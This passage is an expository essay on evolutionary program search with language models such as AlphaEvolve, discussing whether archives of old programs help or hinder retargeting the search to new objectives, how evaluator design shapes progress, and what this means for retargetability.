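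Whether the old programs help depends on how they work. If a program passes the container's shape to a numerical optimizer, changing one number may be enough to pack the rectangle well. A program that lists finished coordinates still gives a legal packing but offers little help in finding a better one. An experimenter could compare the archive with a fresh start by measuring how often the model reaches the new target from each. If the model succeeds once in 50 attempts with an old program in the prompt and once in 800 without it (invented rates), the archive reduces the selection needed by 4 bits. If old programs lower the rate to one in 3,200, the archive increases it by 2 bits.

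Georgiev and colleagues found that searching on related problems together can improve results. They looked for arrangements of points in which the largest distance between any two points is as small as possible relative to the smallest, and one experiment covered several numbers of points and dimensions. Within a few hours, they improved the best known results for 16 points in the plane and 14 points in space. They think a search method that works well for one case is a good starting point for others. But these programs had to do well on several problems at once, so the result doesn't show whether an archive built for one objective helps with the next.

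In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each program has to improve the best construction found so far, so the objective changes during a run with every new record. A program's old score may then overstate how useful it is as a parent.

An old archive can also slow the search down. Selection has discarded programs that did badly on the old task, including some that might have suited the new one. Doerr and colleagues showed for bit strings that recovering from even a tiny change in the target can take about as long as starting over. A cautious user could start half the islands from the old archive and half from the original program.

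Changing the evaluator can make a search easier even when the target set stays the same. For the cylinders, counting the pairs that touch would have given most arrangements the same score, leaving no basis for selecting among them. Georgiev and colleagues instead scored how far each pair was from touching, so the score improved as pairs got closer. For seven cylinders, the total error fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. For eight, the search couldn't get it below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the maximum.

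Changing a few lines of the evaluator can redirect a search loop, but retargetability in Flint's sense also requires the loop to be just as good at reaching the new target. Program search only partly meets this requirement. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements raise the score smoothly, and that it sometimes does poorly otherwise. The loop may also become less retargetable during a run, as its archive fills with programs chosen for the old target. Emptying the archive reverses this effect if the model's weights are frozen, but a model trained during the search keeps what it learned from the old scores.
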